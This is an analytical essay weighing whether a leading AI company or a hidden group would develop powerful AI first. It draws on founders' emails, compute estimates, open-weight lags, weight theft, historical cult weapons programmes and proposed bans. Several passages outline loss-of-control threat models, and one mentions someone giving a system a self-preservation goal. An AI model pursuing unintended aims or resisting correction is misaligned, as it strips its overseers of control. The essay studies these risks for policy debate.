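# Is it better for a leading company or an underground group to develop powerful AI first?

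## What does the argument say, and what does it assume?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some of these companies' leaders also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. A common argument for continuing is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a large, visible company to build it first than for a group working in secret to do so. People have used versions of this argument to justify founding AI companies and to oppose broad pauses in development.

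Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A leading company is a legally registered developer at or near that frontier, known to governments and the public. An underground group is any developer that hides its work from the authorities and the public. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). It produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models without asking permission.

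### Three dangers

Which developer is safer depends partly on the danger. One danger is misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can correct them. A third is concentration of power, in which a small group uses its control of AI to gain lasting power over everyone else.

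In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats control and power as separate problems. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than people behave as its developers intend, and that even if somebody found out, the world would still lack political institutions able to stop a person, a company or a government from abusing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) divides the main security threats in much the same way: AI systems with unpredictable goals, misuse by small actors, and misuse by large ones, possibly ending in global totalitarianism. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

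Which developer is more dangerous can depend on the risk. A terrorist cell is the obvious worry for misuse, but a company with money, customers and political connections may be the greater worry for concentration of power. Avoiding loss of control depends more on skill and patience than on motive, so a well-meaning team in a hurry could fail as badly as a malicious one.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument rests on these claims:

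1. Someone will build powerful AI.
2. If the leading company does not, a hidden group may.
3. It matters greatly who is first.
4. Powerful AI would be safer in the company's hands than in the hidden group's.

Amodei has put the claim of inevitability strongly, describing a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). "Inevitable" could mean that powerful AI is certain to arrive someday, even if decades late, or that it is certain to arrive at roughly the same date whatever one developer does. Only the second meaning makes restraint pointless. Anthropic concedes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but says it has to prepare for the outcomes it anticipates, not the ones it hopes for. Bengio describes the race as a failure of coordination. He argues that if companies and countries could coordinate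 perfectly, they could refrain from experiments that carry a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI.

People who argue from inevitability often have a visible rival in mind, which makes the claim about a hidden group harder to support from their writings. According to a summary of Amodei's essay by the website i-SCOOP, he argues that stopping development in democracies would give authoritarian states the advantage, and he wants export controls to keep advanced chips from them. Evidence that a foreign government with a well-known AI industry could catch up is not evidence that an underground group could.

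How much it matters to be first depends largely on how fast AI improves. Bengio points out that a single trained system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, working without a break and possibly all inside one corporation. Those copies might take AI from human level to far beyond it in months, so a developer with a short lead in time could have an enormous lead in capability. If progress is slower, rivals catch up and being first matters less.

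The builder's identity also hardly matters if no developer can control the system. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in a January 2018 email that OpenAI (2024) later published: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The order of arrival therefore matters most where progress is fast and control is difficult but possible for a developer who takes enough care.

The argument that a company would be safer is partly about its character and partly about its circumstances. A registered firm has an address, employees who can talk to journalists, and assets that a court can seize. Whether those facts make its AI safer is an empirical question that depends on what the firm does under commercial pressure.

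### What the premises do not establish

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that it would be better for the company to develop powerful AI first than for the underground group to do so. The company could be the safer of the two and still be far too dangerous. People often draw two stronger conclusions, that governments should not restrict the company and that there should be only one such company, but each of these needs a further premise.

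When applied to restrictions on the company, the argument is incomplete, because a restriction can lower the overall risk of catastrophe even if it makes the hidden group more likely to win. Assuming that one of them succeeds, the overall risk is (1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *u*, where *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the company arrives first, *u* is the chance if the hidden group does, and *q* is the chance that the hidden group wins. With invented figures of 10% for *c*, 50% for *u* and 2% for *q*, the risk is 10.8%. If a safety law slows the company down, cutting *c* to 7% but raising *q* to 5%, the risk falls to about 9.2%, even though the hidden group's chance of winning has more than doubled. With these figures, the law increases the overall risk only if it raises *q* above about 9%.

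So an opponent of the law has to show that it would help hidden groups a lot and make the company only slightly safer, and the four premises establish neither. The sum also leaves out the possibility that a law delays everyone, which would give researchers more time to work on control.

The case for a single company has a different gap. A second visible developer might make both rush, but it might also prevent either from dominating. Anyone who favors a single company must assume that the danger of rushing outweighs the protection against domination, and comparing a company with a hidden group doesn't show whether it does. Several founders of today's leading companies started out believing that the protection mattered more.

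### Where the reasoning comes from

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of correspondence from the lawsuit between the two men and from OpenAI's blog.

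Google owned DeepMind and was the developer that OpenAI's founders most feared. Altman accepted that powerful AI was coming and that it mattered who developed it first, and he concluded that the leading company should *not* be first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He also promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, so in this early text he considered powerful AI inevitable and still favored restrictions.

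A month later Altman described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. In the same email he proposed putting five people in charge, including himself and Musk. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. Musk's main fear was concentration of power, and in February 2016 he told colleagues that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

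OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman compared this to human society, where the well-meaning majority restrains the occasional villain. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that they had worried about the wrong problem, because both had assumed that whoever built a superhuman AI would be able to use it.

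Alexander pictured a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests, so Dr. Good can hope to win only if most of the best researchers join him. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research", because Dr. Amoral can download whatever Dr. Good publishes and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

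His argument against openness depended on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. He accepted that openness has a real benefit if progress is slow and control is easy, because it stops a sole owner from amassing too much power. He thought openness becomes reckless if control is difficult and there is a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI. He also considered rule by a corporation a much smaller evil than extinction, and he trusted governments to break up a company that grew too strong. Readers who take concentration of power more seriously, or who doubt that a government would notice in time, will find his case weaker.

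OpenAI's founders quickly conceded part of the argument. When a correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous who had "access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He thought it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer. He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

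By 2017 OpenAI's founders feared that one of their own could become a dictator. OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for compute and was planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly", leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board.

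OpenAI published these emails while fighting Musk in court, and its commentary gives its own side of the dispute. The passage on absolute control also appears in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. It bears on the claim that the right company would be safer, because two of OpenAI's founders feared, within two years of starting the laboratory to keep one man from controlling AGI, that it would give that control to another man.

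Anthropic gave its reasons later and more guardedly. Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, according to the blog essay *Two Anthropics*. In its *Core views*, Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this research might speed up the development of dangerous technology. It also wrote that if nobody can make very advanced AI safe, "we must not develop or deploy" it, and the company's task would be to produce evidence of the problem and warn others.

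Anthropic makes a short version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The claim is about multiple labs being at the frontier, rather than one company being first, and the less careful developers need not be hidden. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Anthropic's own words by paraphrasing the passage as a case for Anthropic building powerful AI first.

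The same reasoning has supported the founding of one rival after another. Altman and Musk set up OpenAI to keep Google from winning, and former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic on the view that AI was coming anyway. Musk started a third company, xAI, in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he complained that year that OpenAI, created as a "counterweight to Google", had become a profit-seeking company effectively controlled by Microsoft. "Better us than them" gives no reason to favour the current leader, since any newcomers who think they are more careful can make the same argument.

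Each new company also makes it more likely that someone will build powerful AI soon. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind is more dangerous with a credible competitor than it was without a close one. In his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak points out that Anthropic's case does not address how the company's actions would affect other laboratories, or the strong incentives to accelerate that its own founders, funders and staff would face. These objections show that Anthropic's founders needed a view about how rivals would respond, as well as confidence in their own intentions, but not that founding the company was a mistake.

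### What "underground" can mean

None of these founding disputes was mainly about a group in hiding, and the word "underground" covers developers with little in common.

People usually picture the underground group as criminals or extremists, who might want a weapon or money. Bengio also mentions a small minority of people who would welcome AI rulers, perhaps because they value intelligence above humanity, and who might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. Such a group could avoid much of the work by taking what others have made. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises the possibility that unknown people or organisations could build on OpenAI's published research. Alexander's Dr. Amoral also builds on others' work, but he is careless rather than criminal, and the real people Alexander had in mind led teams already known in the field.

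A laboratory that defies a ban is a different case, because it operated legally until the ban took effect. Its staff may be the same people as before, with the same skills and the same opinion of the risks. The claim that bans help outlaws depends heavily on such laboratories, and on how much of their compute and talent they could keep in hiding.

Secret state programmes have resources that neither a leading company nor an underground group can match. A government can pay for data centres, guard them, punish anyone who talks, and steal technology from others. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI itself: a nonprofit, then a for-profit company, and finally a "Government project", with no date attached. A visible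 company could therefore become a state programme, which the state could then make secret.

The last kind is a secret project inside a known company. The developer is then both the leading company and the hidden group, so the two options are no longer distinct. The public may know the firm's name, products and chief executive without knowing what its best system can do. Alexander considered the possibility that a big corporation might secretly build an AI more powerful than the US government, but found it "hard to get too excited about" compared with extinction. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered him with a campaign to turn public opinion against "secret, large-scale AI projects". Hibbard believed that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If he was right, the hidden developers most likely to succeed are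 states and large companies, and a small outlaw group would have to get its compute, or a finished model, from someone else.

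## Could an underground group build powerful AI before the leading companies?

So far, large-scale computing has mattered as much as Hibbard expected. In recent years, the most capable models have all come from developers with enormous data centres. An underground group could train its own model from scratch, build on published weights, or steal a finished model. Copying a model costs far less than training one, but the copy is at best as capable as the original.

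### Training from scratch

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a table of estimates for many models. It lists 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. The table has no figures for the leading American models of 2026, which may have used more compute.

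The sites that do this work are easy to notice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of specialised chips that use as much power as small cities. AllMind AI's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio costs about $18 billion and draws about 691 megawatts, and that xAI's Colossus 2 holds about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

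A smaller site gives a better idea of what a hidden group would need. Globaia's dataset, which draws on Epoch's work, lists an xAI facility in Atlanta with 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1,400 older ones. The facility seems to use about 17 megawatts and to have cost about $660 million, though the dataset omits the units. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly 40% of its rated peak, the 11,000 chips would take about 15 days to repeat the training run of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026. Epoch puts that run at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would take nearly six months to repeat GPT-5's run and more than three and a half years to repeat Grok 4's.

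At the same price per chip, 1,000 H100s would cost a little under $60 million and could repeat the Kimi run in less than six months. A rich criminal organisation or cult might raise that much money. But besides the final run, developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and people. The leading companies employ thousands of staff. A hidden group has to recruit from a small pool of specialists who can earn very high salaries legally, and each new recruit might expose the group.

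The group would also have to buy or rent its chips without attracting attention. It might spread them over many small sites. In April 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published a post on whether such covert training could undermine an international ban.

Criminals and extremists would struggle with all of these obstacles. For a laboratory that went underground after a ban, the main problem would be getting chips and electricity. A secret project inside a leading company would already have everything it needed. For an outsider without government backing, training a frontier model from scratch seems infeasible with today's methods, but training one a year or two behind the frontier may be feasible.

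### Building on open weights

Anyone can download a model that its developer has published instead of training one. Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests, or benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

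Epoch AI used a lenient test for the open models. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

The true lag is probably even longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Six to eight months seems a fairer estimate than four,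 though both are short lags.

Kimi K3 shows how capable a model a group can now get for free. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced it on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model then available, with 2.7 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), though Moonshot puts the figure at 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek V4, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

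Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. It also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but a group already breaking the law would be unlikely to comply. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. A group could therefore rent the model without owning any chips, although a provider could cut it off.

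Running K3 privately takes more hardware than a home computer has, but far less than training it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the Atlanta site's price per chip, these would cost about $2 million.

A six-month lag behind the frontier offers little protection against misuse, since an older model may be good enough for somebody who wants help with a weapon, but the lag is a much bigger obstacle to being first. A group that downloads K3 has the same model as everyone else who downloads it, and the leaders are already working on something better. To overtake them, the group would have to improve its copy faster than they improve their own models, with a tiny fraction of their compute. It would also depend on visible companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their models.

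### How long would catching up take?

A group with little compute can wait for training to become cheaper. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer calculations, and most writers call this algorithmic progress. If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year and the group has a fraction *s* of the leader's compute, it can match today's frontier after *t* years, where

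*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*r*).

A group with 100 H100s could supply 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about five months, which is a thousandth of the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The group would need about 6.3 years to match today's frontier if efficiency triples every year, and much less time at the higher rates some researchers have estimated.

| Group's share of the leader's compute | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
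|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

The rate of 3 comes from an earlier study by Ho and others, published in 2024. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a rate of about 6. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to

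*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms.

To separate the two, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on which family is used. It is 4 with Llama 2 alone and 20 with Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

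The rate of 60 times a year is the highest of several estimates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, its author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope was 16 times a year, and an average using the author's subjective weights was about 60. The author forecast a lower rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

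The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' central figure tracks progress among the most capable models, while MIRI's tracks the decline in the resources needed to match an existing capability. Those resources can fall faster, because latecomers know that the capability is possible and can learn from the developers who reached it first. MIRI's figures also include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's answers and so benefit from compute not counted in their own totals.

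Some of the higher rate may not be real, since newer models may have trained on questions that resemble the tests. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, and that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a hidden group could not get the whole gain from reading papers, because it would also need the data. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot claims a much smaller gain, saying that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier.

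The leader's advantage can also be smaller than a large gap in compute suggests. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute, although the margins of error overlap widely. xAI seems to have used Grok 4's compute poorly, since GPT-5 also scored higher with about an eighth as much.

Even the fastest rate of algorithmic progress does not put the group ahead. If algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year, a group with a thousandth of the leaders' compute reaches the October 2026 frontier in about September 2030. By then the leaders have had almost four more years, and they benefit from better algorithms too. If they use the same algorithms as the group and keep a thousand times its compute, their advantage remains a thousandfold at any rate of progress.

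The group can therefore overtake the leading companies only if they stop, if it steals their work, or if it finds a much cheaper method that they don't have. If they stopped, the group would have more time, but the progress it depends on might also slow, because they do much of the research. If the rate of progress fell to 2 times a year, the group would need about ten years.

### Stealing a model

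Stealing a leading company's model weights would give the group a frontier model at once. Weights are a computer file, so a copy works as well as the original, and the group can try to remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model. The group needs hacking skills or help from an insider to steal the weights, and enough chips to run the model.

A group that steals a model catches up only to that model. The developer still has its staff, its data and whatever it was building next, so the group would have to steal again to keep up. Compute also limits what the group can do with the copy. In Bengio's scenario, one company runs hundreds of thousands of AI systems that do AI research, which requires enough chips to run them all. If the leading company can run 300,000 copies, a group with a thousandth of its compute can run 300.

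A thief could still be first if a company has trained a powerful system and is holding it back for tests. The thief could skip the tests and use the system before the company does, as Alexander feared Dr. Amoral would. Good security would then matter more to the company than a longer lead, because it can't safely take the time to test carefully if somebody could steal the model in the meantime.

### A much cheaper method

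All these calculations assume that powerful AI will come from something like today's large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks it won't. He defends an older scenario, "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little compute builds a superhuman system before the world notices.

His main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, its outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that has to be simple enough for a small genome to specify. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain design, which has evolved little since our split from chimpanzees. Nobody understands how this algorithm works, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He doubts that language models, which get most of their ability from imitating human text, will ever found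 and run a billion-dollar company without help.

Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. That would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s could supply in about two months. He also expects that going from the first impressive results to a system far beyond human ability would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over at most two years. *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could use the method once it is known.

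Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet, despite the profit it would bring. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. He estimates that the discovery is "probably 5 to 25 years" away and admits that nobody knows.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay accepts that a new method may come but disputes that it would arrive complete. The commenter expects developers to build weaker versions first, combine them with language models, and need very large clusters to make them work. On this view, somebody with far more chips will have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming graphics card.

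Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, as an example of AI quickly surpassing human skill. The reply's author uses Go to test this example, and estimates that a system like AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. A basement group might struggle to supply that much more compute, but a leading company could do it easily.

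Research on past advances also suggests that large developers have the advantage. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. The team found that the biggest algorithmic improvements had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This is fairly good evidence about language models, but weaker evidence about the kind of method Byrnes has in mind, which would work differently.

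Some of Yudkowsky's critics think more compute would be needed, but not more than an underground group could obtain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years of learning and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. A thousand H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in ten months. If a brain-like method exists, the hard part is discovering it, and having a data centre doesn't guarantee that.

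The scenario gives only limited support to the fear of underground groups. Byrnes expects the crucial ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, so the discoverers could be working openly. If they publish too early, a leading company can run the same method on thousands of times as many chips. They stay ahead only if they keep the method secret until their system is far more capable than anyone else's. Byrnes estimates that this could take two years or almost no time.

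The scenario also gives a leading company little reason to hurry. Building larger language models would keep a basement group from getting there first only if those models led to powerful AI sooner, and Byrnes thinks they never will. The possibility is worth taking seriously because nobody can rule it out, but so far it rests on an argument about the brain, and no working system supports it.

### What a rich cult managed

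The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of how far money and secrecy can take an outlaw group. In the early 1990s it organised the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group yet discovered, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. Its scientists grew anthrax and released it from an office building and from trucks near the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. According to OODA Loop, the wet mixture clogged their sprayers, and the strains they had ordered from a commercial supplier were harmless.

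The cult's chemists had more success. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult also worked on nuclear weapons (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016, *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*) but never built one.

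Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult's weapons programmes, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and his team interviewed cult members, some of them on death row. He attributed the difference between the chemical and biological programmes to the kind of skill each required. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but for biological weapons, he said at the study's launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

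Training a frontier model is closer to Aum's biological weapons work, because it depends on experience that engineers gain from earlier large runs. Running or adapting a published model is closer to its chemical weapons work. The comparison has become less reassuring as developers publish more. Moonshot's technical report and training software set out some of what engineers would otherwise learn by experience, and AI models can themselves help with code and faulty equipment. Bleek also concludes that repeated failures did not deter Aum, and a group that can afford several failed training runs may learn from them.

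Aum also did its worst harm with old technology. German chemists had discovered sarin in the 1930s, so the cult only had to make it, which it did without coming close to leading any field of research. A similar group today would have more reason to misuse a model that others had built than to try to build a better one.

### Secret state programmes

A government could overcome most of the obstacles that would stop a cult, if necessary by ordering companies to hand over their chips and staff. Hiding the data centres is harder. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes them as "costly to conceal", and Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images and permits and has reported on Huawei's Horinger site in China.

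A state can avoid detection by hiding what a site is for. A data centre that officially serves ordinary customers can train a secret model, and its roof and cooling equipment will look the same from above. Few governments have enough chips within their borders to try this. More may in future, since the United States agreed in May 2025 that frontier data centres could be built in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A host government could in principle seize these data centres, though it would still need people who could run them.

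China is the most plausible case outside the United States. Its companies already publish models within months of the frontier, and a secret programme could pool their chips and engineers. Such a programme would be a serious competitor, but it would still have to make up for any shortage of compute through theft, better methods or a pause elsewhere. The US government would have an easier start because it could take over a company that already leads, as Brockman's 2017 plan for an eventual "Government project" envisaged, and continue the work in publicly known data centres.

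## Would restricting AI companies push development underground?

A hidden group has little chance of overtaking leading companies that keep working. If governments ordered those companies to stop, the group would no longer be racing them and would only have to avoid discovery long enough to develop powerful AI.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) adapts an old slogan against gun control: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The essay responds to a public statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. The essay predicts that research would move to China, that North Korea or Iran might pursue it covertly, and that criminals might work from leaked code. It also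 argues that only a "good" superintelligence can protect people from a bad one, so a ban would leave law-abiding people defenceless.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose expects illegal labs to appear inside the countries that pause and to use computers in countries that don't. She also expects the researchers who care least about safety to take jobs with foreign employers, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the pause to invest more to get ahead. Enforcement would become harder each year as hardware got cheaper. Her argument applies even if little research continues, because a ban would stop the people who obey laws and worry about risk, leaving the remaining research to people less likely to do either.

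Belrose assumes, however, that the pause covers only some countries. Much of the development she fears would therefore be legal where it happened. She thinks a worldwide pause is very unlikely, and that a global authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. Her objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a ban that binds both the United States and China.

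Some supporters of a ban accept her point about single countries. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose a purely American ban on new data centres, although their organisation, ControlAI, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. They expect that companies would build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms instead. They want an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

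### The reply from supporters of a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known case for a worldwide ban. They answer the objection about outlaws in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website. They argue that a ban adopted today would not have to be very invasive, because a cutting-edge model needs vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments could monitor those and leave ordinary computer users alone, much as they control nuclear materials without searching every home.

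*Why a research ban?* accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network to share results. But it predicts that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest, who would have far less funding than researchers have today. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Most AI researchers want to publish, earn a good salary and be respected by their colleagues, and an underground laboratory can offer little of that.

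Scher (2026), who also works at MIRI, makes a more cautious guess in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimating that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. Public opinion might help. In a poll accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

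If research effort fell to a tenth and algorithms improved a tenth as fast, a group that would have needed four years to match today's frontier would need about forty. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. AI systems may also take over much of the research. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any treaty takes effect, and notes that they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

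Yudkowsky and Soares concede that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. Enforcement would then have to become "onerous", and it would fail sooner. They propose banning research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. This might keep the hardware requirement high, but it would also give more people something to hide, because the restrictions would extend beyond a few dozen companies and governments to anyone with a good idea and a handful of chips.

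### Different restrictions give different reasons to hide

Under a total ban, a laboratory would have to close, move abroad or continue in secret. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill of this kind. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. People who tried to get around the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Such penalties would deter nearly everyone with a career to lose. Those who continued would be unusually determined or backed by a government.

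The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A company can wait out a pause if it expects to resume work, so it has less reason to go underground than it would under a permanent ban. This no longer holds if the pause has no clear end.

A compute threshold bans only the largest training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate in which participants suggested banning models that took more compute to train than GPT-4, while leaving smaller ones legal or lightly regulated. A company under such a rule can make progress without hiding, by staying below the limit and looking for algorithms that get more out of the permitted compute. The threshold could then gradually stop covering the models that matter.

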